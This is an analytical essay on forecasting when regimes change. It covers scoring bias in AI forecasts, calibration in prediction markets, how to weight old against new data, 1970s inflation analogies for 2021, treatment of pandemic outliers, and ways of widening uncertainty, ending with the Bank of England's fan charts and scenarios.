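The record so far leans towards underestimates, and part of the reason may be the choice of questions. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes one way this happens. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening within ten years, and the risk is constant over time. After two years, about four of the events will have happened and the rest will still be open. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will conclude that the forecaster underestimated, because all of those events happened despite being given a 20% chance.

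Lehmann looked for this bias in 2,018 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that had been settled by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date, but including them raised how often events occurred at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed.

Scoring forecasts early can exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI, especially on questions about when AI will first do something. The Olympiad question from 2022 had an answer by 2025 only because AI won gold that early. Excluding it raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to the results from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%, so both groups still underestimated progress. Todd's scoring has a similar problem because it came more than two months before the end of 2026. The best score on a benchmark can only go up,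 so by October a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high.

Collections of bold claims give the opposite impression. By September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades high-profile public predictions about AI, had settled five of the 11 it tracks. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. In the other four, forecasters expected too much too soon, including Elon Musk, who predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

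The AI Digest survey is the fairest sample here because its organisers chose the questions and the deadline in advance. Its participants only slightly underestimated progress on most benchmarks, but they already expected much faster progress than most people did.

### From capabilities to politics

Success at forecasting AI benchmarks may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting how governments and the public will respond. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argued on 1 December that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs. Nardo argued that the future of AI now depends more on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture, where extrapolation helps little and the same forecasters have done worse.

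Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves, then into agents. But the surge in AI propaganda was much smaller than he predicted, the internet did not split into ideological camps, and AI does not seem to have shifted people's political views. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality they are still competing with one another.

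This is largely one person's record, and Nardo selected the examples. The AI Digest survey is a better test because hundreds of people answered both kinds of question. They came close on most benchmarks but overestimated public concern about technology threefold, and the AI Futures Project also lists public attention as its biggest error. The 2022 tournament also suggests that accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another, since superforecasters had built their records largely on geopolitics and then did worst on AI.

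A simple explanation, which involves no special skill in either field, is that each forecaster expects about the same amount of change everywhere. Someone who expects large changes will look good on AI capabilities and bad on politics, where much stays the same from year to year, while someone who expects little change will have the opposite record.

Prediction markets also show that the meaning of a probability can depend on the subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, by fitting

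log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price

If a is near zero, a slope b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and one below 1 means they are too extreme. On Kalshi, political contracts between a week and a month from closing had a slope of 1.83, while weather contracts in their last hour had a slope of 0.69. Across all horizons, contracts priced at 75 cents resolved yes about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time for weather.

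*The knowability of the future*, a study of about a million contracts in 12 domains, finds that market probabilities are highly calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic biases in some highly consequential areas. Both findings can be true because errors in opposite directions can cancel in a pooled record. Markets have different traders in each domain, so these findings don't show whether an individual's skill carries over from one domain to another. They are still a good reason to keep a separate track record for each subject.

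Forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions may not be accurate on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, so we cannot use the results to decide which of those views to trust.

Political forecasts are also harder to score, and therefore harder to learn from. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

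## Which past data to keep and when to move the central forecast

Todd's forecasts in early 2025 fell halfway between an older trend in AI progress, based on several years of data, and a faster one, based on about one year. Any forecaster who suspects a regime change faces the same choice. Data from before the change may no longer apply, but data from after it are scarce, so their average is noisy.

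### Stale data against few data

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the new mean of a series after a change moved it by δ. The forecaster has 40 observations from before the change and 4 from after it, each equal to the mean at the time plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

An average of the four new observations is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 1/4, or 0.25. Pooling all 44 observations cuts the noise, but most of them are centred on the old mean, so the error is

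(40δ/44)² + 1/44

If the mean moved by 1, this is 0.85, more than three times the error from using only the new data. If it moved by 0.3, the error from pooling is only 0.10. The two options are equally good when the shift is about 0.52. With n old observations and m new ones, the break-even shift is given by

δ² = 1/m + 1/n

After one new observation, discarding the 40 older ones is justified only if the mean has moved by more than a full standard deviation. After 16 new observations, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is enough.

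The forecaster doesn't know δ, but can estimate it with the difference between the new average and the old one. The standard error of that estimate equals the break-even shift, so the forecaster can't reliably tell from the data which option is better unless the shift is well above break-even.

The forecaster can also mix the two averages. At the break-even shift, weighting the old average 45% and the new one 55% gives an error of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for either pooling or starting afresh. Todd's compromise was therefore reasonable, even though it turned out too low. In general, the best mix gives each old observation a weight of 1/(1 + nδ²) relative to a new one. With 40 old observations, this weight is about a fifth for a shift of 0.3 and 1/41 for a shift of 1.

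### Windows, discounts and averages

Forecasters use several rules that don't require them to know δ. A rolling window keeps only a fixed number of the most recent observations. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of each observation by a constant factor every period. With a factor of 0.9, the weights add up to about 10 observations, however long the record is. The old regime still has about 66% of the weight four periods after a change, and about 10% after 22 periods.

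The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied a third option, making a forecast from each of many windows and averaging the results. Every window includes recent observations, but only the longest include old ones, so old data count for less and the forecaster doesn't have to choose a cutoff.

The table applies these rules to the 44 observations. The average over windows uses windows of the last 4, 8, 12 and so on up to all 44 observations.

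| Mean squared error | No shift | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.52 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44, equal weights | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Last 4 only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Average over 11 windows | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Best mix if δ were known | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Discounting and averaging are good defaults for someone who is unsure whether anything has changed. They lose little accuracy if nothing has, and for small and moderate shifts they do better than either keeping all the old data at full weight or dropping it. But they respond too slowly to a large shift, when the forecaster should drop most of the old data.

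Another approach is to let the data choose the window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. The method compares the mean of all 500 with the mean of the latest 250, and measures how much worse the longer window fits the recent data. For squared errors, the extra loss is

(difference between the two regimes' averages)² / 4

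If using the whole window instead of only its newer half increases the loss on recent data by more than a threshold, the method drops the older half. With hundreds of observations in each half and noise of standard deviation 1, chance alone produces an average extra loss of 0.002, while a shift of 0.3 adds 0.0225, so the test can detect even a small change. With 40 old observations and 4 new ones, chance produces 0.23 and a shift of 0.3 adds only 0.07. Choosing a window from the data works well with hundreds of recent observations, but few annual forecasters have that many.

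With enough data, choosing a window of recent observations carries little risk. In the simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), using the data to choose the window cut the typical forecast error by at least 28% compared with using the full sample when the process had changed. When the process had not changed, this method reduced accuracy only slightly.

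The best way to weight past data also depends on how the world changes. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes work by Pesaran and colleagues in which exponential weights are close to optimal when the process changes often by small amounts. When it changes rarely but by a lot, the best weights are constant within each regime and drop in a single step at the break. The same paper concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window or weights.

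Forecasters have reason to use a longer record to estimate the spread of a forecast than to estimate its centre, because an old crisis may be a poor guide to the current average but still show how large errors can get. Financial forecasters commonly use windows of 60 or 120 months. Before the 2008 crisis, these windows covered a calm period and left out earlier turbulence, so they understated the risk.

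### Correcting the intercept

A forecaster can also keep the old model and add its recent errors to the next forecast, which economists call intercept correction. Michael Clements and David Hendry, who developed the theory, found that when forecasts fail after a break, the usual cause is a shift in average levels. Correcting the constant term can offset such a shift without changing the rest of the model. A bank that multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor is making a similar correction.

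Adding one year's full error to the next forecast also adds that year's noise. In the example above, this correction improves on the uncorrected old average only if the mean has moved by at least about one standard deviation. If the correction is instead the average of four errors, a move of half a standard deviation is enough.

### Borrowing errors from the 1970s

None of these methods can help before the new regime has produced data, which was the problem with forecasting inflation in December 2020. Stevanović shows that models designed to adapt did no better than a simple one. Inflation averaged 6.93% in 2021. A model that switches between a low- and a high-inflation regime predicted 3.29%, because nothing in the recent data indicated the high regime. Another, with parameters that drift over time, predicted 1.73%, because it fitted the low inflation of 2020 as the start of a new trend.

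Stevanović instead borrows information from an earlier regime. The starting point is a standard model in which inflation each month depends on a constant, the previous month's inflation and the previous month's surprise. Fitted to data from 1960 to 2020, it predicts 3.52% for 2021. Stevanović then corrects it in four ways:

- **Errors from one episode.** Fit the model to data up to January 1978, forecast the next 12 months, and add the resulting errors to the 2021 forecasts month by month.
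- **Average errors.** Fit the model to data from before the first oil shock, forecast from each of the 96 months of 1973–1980, and add the average error at each horizon.
- **Re-estimation.** Fit the model only to data from 1973–1980.
- **Kernel weights.** Use all the data, but weight each month by how closely the growth in oil prices matched that of December 2020. The weights leave the equivalent of about 33 months of data.

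The last column of the table, calculated from the monthly forecasts, gives the average size of the monthly errors.

| Method | Forecast for 2021 | Average monthly error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.52% | 3.5 |
| Errors from 1978–1979 | 6.83% | 2.8 |
| Average errors, 1973–1980 | 5.00% | 2.6 |
| Re-estimation on 1973–1980 | 6.19% | 2.1 |
| Kernel weights | 7.82% | 1.9 |

All four corrections helped, but the 6.83% forecast came within 0.1 points of the outcome only because large monthly errors cancelled out. It was 4.9 points too high for August and 6.9 points too low for October, and it was the least accurate of the four by the monthly measure.

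The kernel method did best month by month, but its estimates imply that inflation would keep rising toward about 14%. Re-estimation implies a long-run inflation rate of about 8%. Inflation fell back after about two years, so a forecaster who kept using either model would have needed to notice when the analogy no longer held.

Stevanović also applied the methods to eight other price indices. Re-estimation came closest for five, kernel weights for two and the 1978–1979 errors for one. (The text says kernel weights came closest for three, but the table shows that the 1978–1979 errors were closer for nonferrous metals.) No method was reliable for every index. For core consumer prices, which rose by 5.3%, kernel weights predicted 2.2%, hardly better than no correction.

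Stevanović's experiment with language models used personas instead of statistical weights. He ran Claude and ChatGPT 120 times in total, with data available in January, April, July and October 2021. With January's data, the persona of an economist who remembered the 1970s predicted 3.87% on average, and that of a younger economist predicted 2.42%. With April's data the forecasts were 5.33% and 3.63%, and with October's they were 6.08% and 5.70%. The forecasts from a persona with no biography always fell in between.

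Telling the models to remember the 1970s was a weak correction, even though their training data may have included the 2021 surge. In January, the experienced persona's forecast was only slightly higher than the uncorrected statistical model's, while all four explicit corrections produced much higher forecasts.

### Whether hindsight chose the analogy

The obvious objection is that Stevanović chose the 1970s in hindsight, knowing that inflation had surged again. Stevanović first tried the approach in May 2021, which partly answers this, but published these results almost five years later. The objection can be tested in several ways.

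One check is to vary the dates of the estimation window. Of 56 windows that start between 1970 and 1977 and end between 1978 and 1984, 34 give forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, so re-estimation doesn't depend on one lucky window. The choice of software has some effect, because the 1973–1980 window gives 6.19% in one program and 7.69% in another.

Borrowing errors from a single episode is much more sensitive to the choice of starting date. Starting dates between September 1977 and April 1979 give inflation forecasts of 6% to 8%, but many in 1974 and 1975 give forecasts of falling prices, because inflation fell in the recession after the first oil shock. The average over all 96 starting dates is a fairer measure of how much the analogy would have helped someone who knew only that the 1970s were relevant. It closes about 43% of the gap between the uncorrected forecast and the outcome.

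Stevanović also tested the methods on 1979, using the first oil shock as the analogy. Inflation that year was 12.45%, and the uncorrected model predicted 8.00%. Adding the errors from 1973 gave 12.92%, though large monthly errors again cancelled out. Re-estimation gave 9.08%, and kernel weights gave 7.71%, slightly worse than the uncorrected model.

However, inflation surged in both 1979 and 2021, and a fair test also needs false alarms. The summer of 2008 is a good candidate. Oil had doubled in a year to more than $140 a barrel and inflation had passed 5%, so a forecaster could easily have used the 1970s as a guide. Inflation then fell sharply in the financial crisis. Stevanović rules out 2008 as an analogy for 2021 because the crisis reduced demand, but a forecaster in July 2008 did not yet know that would happen.

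We can also check whether the signals were visible at the time. Stevanović's case relies partly on the New York Fed's supply-chain index, which was reportedly four standard deviations above average in December 2020. But nobody could have used the index then, because the New York Fed's economists introduced it in January 2022 (Liberty Street Economics, 2022). The figure is also doubtful. FreightWaves' *New index measures supply chain pressure* (2022) put the index at 4.43 in October 2021, up 2,115% in a year, which implies a value of about 0.2 in October 2020. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index* (2023), the index peaked at 4.3 at the end of 2021. It rose quickly in the winter of 2020, but a reading of 4.0 that December would have been close to the later peak.

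Forecasters had some of the underlying information. On 4 January 2021, *Global factory growth ends 2020 close to decade-highs, but supply worsens* (Williamson, 2021) reported that supply delays on a scale rarely seen in two decades were pushing up prices. A careful reader could have seen a reason to expect higher inflation, but not a four-standard-deviation signal.

The strongest evidence of hindsight is that well-informed economists chose other analogies at the time. In July 2021, Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi compared six earlier periods of high inflation for the White House in *Historical parallels to today's inflationary episode*. They preferred the comparison with the years after the Second World War, when shortages and pent-up demand pushed inflation above 20%, but it subsided after two years. During the debate over the 2021 stimulus, Krugman argued in *The macro equivalent of war?* that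 the plan resembled a medium-sized war more than the causes of the 1970s inflation. He noted that the economist Joseph Gagnon had compared it to the Korean War, which brought a single year of high inflation.

These analogies were arguably better than the 1970s for predicting how the surge would end. Gagnon and Rose (2025), in *Why did inflation rise and fall so rapidly?*, still prefer the Korean War, because inflation again fell fast and the Federal Reserve's commitment to low inflation was again credible. The 1970s were a better guide to how high inflation would go in 2021, while the wars were a better guide to how long the surge would last. Forecasters at the time had no reliable way to know which analogy to use for which question.

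So the 1970s analogy was a reasonable choice but far from an obvious one, and a forecaster should have given it some weight rather than adopted it outright. Someone who put a 30% chance on a repeat of the 1970s could have combined the re-estimated forecast with the uncorrected one:

0.3 × 6.19% + 0.7 × 3.52% = 4.3%

This is well below the outcome, but it is what the approach produces without hindsight, and it limits the damage if the analogy is wrong.

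### What to do with an extreme year

Sometimes the problem is a burst of extreme data that may not reflect a lasting change. In April 2020, US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, around 100 times its typical monthly change. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, studied how such data affect a vector autoregression, a common model that predicts several economic series from their own and each other's past values. When they treated March to May 2020 as ordinary months, the model's predictions exploded, even though the dataset covered more than 30 years.

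One solution is to exclude the crisis months from estimation. Schorfheide and Song (2024) did this in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* and otherwise left their model unchanged. The model forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but afterwards it was about as accurate as the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

Lenza and Primiceri keep the data and model the larger shocks. They multiply the usual standard deviation of each month's shocks by a factor s, which is 1 before March 2020 and which they estimate at about 17, 70 and 20 for March, April and May. A month's influence on the estimates is proportional to 1/s², so April 2020 counts for about 1/4,900 of a normal month. For estimating how the economy works, this is almost the same as dropping that month, and the two approaches gave very similar results.

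The two approaches differ in how much uncertainty they imply. A model without the pandemic data assumes that shocks return to their normal size immediately. Lenza and Primiceri assume that the amount by which shocks exceed their normal size shrinks by about 20% a month, so shocks are still about 16 times their normal size in June 2020 and 2.3 times in May 2021. The data available to them could not confirm that rate, so the later figures mostly reflect their assumption. In 2020 they concluded that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it may do so.

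*Pandemic Priors* takes a middle course, using the data to choose how much of the pandemic signal to discount. In its example, the best choice was to discount most of the signal but not all of it. For the central forecast, these methods seem to work about equally well, and all are much better than treating the pandemic as normal, which is what the parameter-drift model that predicted 1.73% inflation for 2021 did. To estimate the uncertainty, I would keep the extreme data but give them less weight over time.

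The Federal Reserve's published uncertainty bands handle this badly. Policymakers base them on the root mean squared error of forecasts over the previous 20 years. Suppose errors are normally 1 point and a single year has an error of 5. The band's half-width is then

√[(19 × 1² + 5²) / 20] = 1.48

The band stays 48% wider for two decades, then returns to normal when the extreme year drops out of the window, even if nothing new has happened. With a discount factor of 0.9 on the squared errors, the half-width would be 1.84 at first, 1.36 after ten years and 1.14 after twenty. Discounting seems more sensible, since a shock should be more relevant to the next few years than to the distant future.

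### Recentring or widening

A forecaster who has been surprised can also keep the central forecast where it is and widen the interval. The forecast then loses precision quickly as the size of the shift grows, because the interval has to widen on both sides to cover a shift in one direction.

Recentring also requires a wider interval, because the new centre is only an estimate. If the centre is the average of m new observations, the interval must be wider by a factor of √(1 + 1/m). The table compares the extra width each approach needs for 90% coverage, relative to an interval centred on the true new mean.

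| Widening around the old centre | Extra width | Recentring on new data | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moved by 0.5 | 12% | 1 observation | 41% |
| Mean moved by 1 | 39% | 4 observations | 12% |
| Mean moved by 2 | 99% | 16 observations | 3% |

After one observation, moving the central forecast fully to match the new data works better than widening the forecast range only if the mean has shifted by more than about one standard deviation. After four observations, a shift of half a standard deviation is enough. More data keep reducing the error introduced by recentring, but not the error from widening around the wrong centre. Widening is therefore a reasonable first response to a single surprise, but recentring is better once several forecasts have missed in the same direction.

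A forecaster who is unsure whether the regime has changed can move the central forecast part of the way. To minimise squared error, the move should equal the probability that the regime has changed multiplied by the estimated shift if it has. In the earlier run-length example, the probability of a new regime was 21% after one error of 2.5, and the new regime's estimated mean was 2.25, so the forecast moved by only 0.46.

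By this standard, economists moved too little in 2021. They raised their forecast for 2022 by about a sixth as much as they raised their forecast for 2021. If lasting shifts and temporary noise both follow normal distributions, carrying a sixth of a surprise into the next year's forecast is right only when the typical lasting shift is less than half the size of the typical temporary one. That ratio might hold in an ordinary year, but it is hard to defend after an error nearly ten times the usual size.

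## How much uncertainty to add

A forecaster who has just missed badly usually has reason to be less sure next time, whether or not they also change their central forecast. If they add too little uncertainty, they will do as badly in the next surprise as they did in the last, but adding too much makes their forecasts too vague to be useful. How much to add depends on how likely it is that the regime has changed and which forecasts a change would affect.

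### The cost of hedging

If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 50% also has an expected score of 0.25, so a forecaster who responds to overconfidence by moving from 90% to 50% does not improve their expected score.

People who rely on a forecast can also lose as much from an underconfident forecast as from an overconfident one. Suppose an event would cost a firm $100 unless it buys protection. If the true chance of the event is 70%, protection is worth buying at any price below $70. A firm given a forecast of 50% will refuse protection at $60, and a firm given a forecast of 90% will pay $80 for it. Each mistake costs $10 on average.

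The log score penalises overconfidence more than equal underconfidence. In the same example, the expected penalty is 0.61 for saying 70%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.76 for 90%. The difference is greater for rare events. If the true chance is 10%, the Brier score treats 1% and 19% as equally bad, but under the log score the extra expected penalty, relative to saying 10%, is nearly five times as large for 1% as for 19%. It therefore makes sense to hedge more when being surprised by an event you had almost ruled out would be especially damaging.

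How much a wrong interval width worsens the expected interval score, where lower is better, depends on the ratio between the stated width and the correct one. If errors are normal, a 90% interval that is too wide or too narrow by a factor of 1.5 raises the expected score by about 20%. Halving the correct width raises it by 52%, and doubling the width raises it by 60%. Making intervals slightly too wide therefore does little harm, but doubling them all as a precaution is about as bad as halving them.

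Since forecasters don't know whether the regime has changed, they should average over the possibilities. In the earlier example of 20 forecasts at 90%, of which 15 came true, there was a 38% chance that the true hit rate had fallen to 70%. The forecaster's next "90%" should therefore become

0.62 × 90% + 0.38 × 70% = 82%

Cutting the stated confidence to 75%, the hit rate in the record, would overcorrect. If there is a 10% chance that the spread of errors has doubled, a 90% interval should be about 10% wider. If the chance is 40%, the interval should be 47% wider, and if it is 70%, 79% wider.

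### Scaling the log odds

To apply such a correction to many probabilities at once, a forecaster can multiply the log odds of each by the same factor:

new log odds = λ × old log odds

A λ below 1 moves probabilities toward 50%, and a λ above 1 moves them toward 0% or 100%. A λ of 0.386 turns 90% into 70%, 99% into about 85%, and 60% into about 54%. The milder correction from 90% to 82% needs a λ of 0.70.

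Scaling keeps forecasts in the same order and requires estimating only one number, so it suits a short record. It works well when the forecaster has been similarly overconfident about everything. But it leaves forecasts of 0% and 100% unchanged, and it treats 50% as the right forecast when nothing is known, which is wrong for rare events. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unlikely events a 1% chance, so they expect one to happen. With a λ of 0.386, each forecast rises to about 15%, so they now expect about 15 of the events to happen.

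The solution is to scale the distance from the base rate instead:

new log odds = base-rate log odds + λ × (old log odds − base-rate log odds)

With a base rate of 5% and the same λ, a forecast of 1% becomes 2.7% and one of 20% becomes 8.8%.

### Mixing with a base rate

A forecaster can also take a weighted average of the forecast p and the base rate b:

new probability = (1 − w) × p + w × b

The weight w is the chance that the forecaster's knowledge of the case is no longer relevant. Mixing and scaling can give the same result at one probability and very different results at others. The table compares them when both are set to turn 90% into 70%.

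| Stated probability | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds multiplied by 0.386 | 54% | 70% | 85% | 93% |
| Equal mix with a base rate of 50% | 55% | 70% | 74.5% | 75% |

Mixing limits how confident a forecast can be. If you would say 50% without your information, and there is a 50% chance that the information is worthless, no amount of it can justify a forecast above 75%. Scaling has no such limit, so very strong evidence can still produce a confident forecast. Scaling is therefore better when a forecaster's method still works but overstates its evidence, and mixing is better when the whole method might have failed.

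Mixing a forecast with a base rate also reduces the penalty when something happens that the forecaster had almost ruled out. If the panel that gave high inflation a 0.5% chance in May 2021 had put a 20% weight on a base rate of, say, 10%, its forecast would have been 2.4%, and its log penalty would have been 3.7 instead of 5.3.

However, a regime change can make the base rate out of date. In the bank example, the base rate of default rose from 10% to 30%, so a borrower the bank had rated at 20% now has a 49% risk. If the bank updates its model but then, out of caution, averages the new rating with the old base rate, its forecast will be 29.5%, which undoes most of the correction.

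The bank could instead estimate a new base rate from the first cases after the change, and count the old one as if it came from a limited number of observations:

new base rate = (recent defaults + m × old base rate) / (recent loans + m)

If four of the first ten loans default and the old rate of 10% counts as ten observations, the estimate is 25%. If the bank gave full weight to 200 old loans, the estimate would be only 11%. The base rate can also come from periods just after similar breaks, such as default rates in past recessions. If no base rate seems credible, combining one with the new data helps little, and the forecaster should describe the possible regimes directly.

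### Mixing two regimes

Suppose that in the old regime inflation averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and in the new one it averages 6% with a standard deviation of 2. A forecaster who puts a 60% chance on the old regime and 40% on the new one has a mean forecast of 3.6%. The variance has two parts:

variance = average variance within the regimes + w(1 − w) × (difference in means)²

Here w is the probability of the new regime. The first part is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the second is 0.4 × 0.6 × 4² = 3.84. The total is 6.04, and almost two-thirds of it comes from not knowing which regime applies.

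That part can disappear quickly. The table shows how one more outcome changes the forecast for the following year, assuming the regime stays the same between the two years.

| | Probability of new regime | Mean | Variance within regimes | Variance from not knowing the regime | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 3.6% | 2.20 | 3.84 | 2.5 |
| After inflation of 2% | 4% | 2.2% | 1.13 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
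| After inflation of 4% | 60% | 4.4% | 2.80 | 3.84 | 2.6 |
| After inflation of 6% | 99.9% | 6.0% | 4.00 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

An outcome of 2% or 6% nearly settles the question, so the forecast narrows, while an outcome of 4% leaves the question as uncertain as before. A forecaster who instead multiplies the old standard deviation by 2.5 starts with roughly the same variance but has no comparable way to tell when to remove the extra width.

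Mixtures also show which outcomes are likely. Inflation near 2% is more than twice as likely as inflation near the mean of 3.6%. A 90% interval from the mixture runs from 0.6% to 8.3%, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives −0.4% to 7.6%. The normal interval includes falling prices, which are unlikely in either regime, and leaves out some of the high inflation that the new regime could bring.

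Shamik Dhar, chief economist at BNY Mellon Investment Management, describes using such mixtures for economic forecasts in *The Bernanke Review* (edited by Aikman and Barwell), which collects responses to a 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England. Dhar's team writes several internally consistent stories about the economy, gives each a normal distribution and a probability, and combines the distributions. Portfolio managers can use the result to judge what is most likely, how much risk to take and what to hedge against.

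A mixture would have helped US economists in November 2021, when they put the chance of core inflation of 4% or more in 2022 at 2.4%. If they had given a 30% weight to a regime in which inflation stayed at the 4.1% they expected for 2021, with a standard deviation of 1 point, that chance would have risen to about 18%. Even a 10% weight would have raised it to 8%. These weights are easy to suggest in hindsight, but the penalty would have been small if inflation had fallen, because an 18% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of only 0.03.

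The main weakness of this method is that the forecaster has to describe a regime they may never have seen. If they get its mean wrong, the mixture can assign high probability to the wrong outcomes. It also gives almost no probability to a third regime that nobody thought of.

### Heavier tails

A forecaster who expects surprises but can't say what kind can assign more probability to extreme errors without widening the forecast much elsewhere. Suppose errors normally have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster allows a 5% chance that the next one comes from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The 90% interval becomes only 11% wider, but the chance of an error larger than 4 rises from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 47. Widening a normal distribution uniformly to get the same chance would make the 90% interval 74% wider.

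Heavier tails are a good permanent precaution against rare breaks, but they help little once ordinary errors have grown. If the true spread doubles, the heavier-tailed interval covers 64% of outcomes, compared with 59% before the adjustment. The forecaster also has to choose the size of the tail largely by judgment, because a short record contains few or no extreme errors.

### Widening only where it is needed

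Suppose a forecaster makes equal numbers of forecasts on four subjects, and the spread of errors has doubled in one of them. Coverage over all four falls from 90% to 82%. Widening every interval by 28% restores overall coverage to 90%, but this is much worse than widening only the intervals for the subject whose errors grew.

| 90% intervals | Coverage in the three stable subjects | Coverage in the changed subject | Average interval score |
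|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 90% | 59% | 6.2 |
| All widened by 28% | 96% | 71% | 5.9 |
| Doubled in the changed subject only | 90% | 90% | 5.2 |

Uniform widening achieves only about 30% of the possible improvement. It makes forecasts for the three stable subjects less informative and leaves forecasts for the changed one badly overconfident. Uniform widening is appropriate when a shared cause has affected every subject, or when the forecaster has too little data to tell the subjects apart.

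Selective widening fails when the forecaster picks the wrong subject. If a forecaster makes five forecasts in each of ten subjects, and each forecast really has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 57% chance that at least one subject will have two or more misses. The subject with the worst record will therefore often be one that has only been unlucky. Without some other reason to think a subject has changed, such as a new technology or law, a forecaster should apply only part of the extra width.

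Uncertainty should also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. In a model that Krüger and Plett matched to German growth forecasts, the typical error is almost constant during the last ten weeks before the end of the target year. It rises steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks ahead, then levels off. Possible regime changes add further uncertainty, because the chance that one will have happened grows with the horizon. Suppose inflation is certainly in the 2% regime today and has a 5% chance each year of switching permanently to the 6% regime. The standard deviation of the forecast is then 1.4 percentage points one year ahead and 2.1 points five years ahead.

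Forecasters should prefer simple rules when setting interval widths for many horizons from a short record. Krüger and Plett tested three methods in simulations with 500 past errors spread over 30 years. A method that assumed normal errors, with a spread that rises smoothly with the horizon, had an average interval score of 5.71 (lower is better), close to the 5.58 from the true distribution. A more flexible method scored 6.01. Doubling the number of forecasts from the same 30 years improved the flexible method's score only to 5.93.

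Sometimes a forecaster should add no uncertainty. US professional forecasters were overconfident one to two years ahead but somewhat too cautious at horizons of less than a year, so widening all their intervals would have made the short-range ones worse. On the prediction market Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time. Multiplying the log odds by 0.386 would turn 75% into 60% and raise the avoidable part of the Brier score from 0.02 to 0.08. Forecasters should check the record for their subject and horizon before adding uncertainty.

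### Fan charts and scenarios

The Bank of England has tried both a single broad band and a set of scenarios. For about three decades it published fan charts, which show a central path for inflation or growth surrounded by bands that widen into the future. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended abolishing the charts.

According to Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Bank of England staff started drawing the bands from the distribution of forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, then used its judgment to adjust the width and the balance between upside and downside risks. It often carried those judgments over from one forecast to the next.

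Bernanke considers past errors a defensible starting point, though they don't reflect changes in the economy or the forecasting process. He objects mainly to the committee's adjustments, which had little or no visible basis in data and so gave "a false sense of precision". The committee also adjusted the charts for different variables without making them consistent. If inflation has become harder to predict, for example, that should usually affect the chart for unemployment too. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts communicated little.

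Bernanke proposed showing the record of past errors, describing the risks in words, and publishing alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. A scenario can show what happens if a particular assumption is wrong, such as the path of energy prices or how wages respond to them, whereas an uncertainty band combines all such possibilities without identifying their causes.

Several contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection doubted that scenarios could replace the bands:

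- Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, argues that choosing a few scenarios from a huge number of candidates is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart.
- Richard Barwell points out that scenarios can illustrate the risks around the most likely outcome but can't locate the mean, which is what policy should depend on.
- David Aikman notes that one can check whether outcomes fell within a fan chart's bands as often as they should, but it is unclear how to hold the Bank to account for its scenarios.

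Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the Bank's fan charts relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for growth. A statistical method beat them in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. This suggests that the Bank could have kept the charts and improved how it drew them.

In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain because of the war in the Middle East, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, says the Bank had omitted a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario. Reuters (2026) reported that in scenario A, the mildest, inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. Scenario C assumed energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets implied at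 the time.

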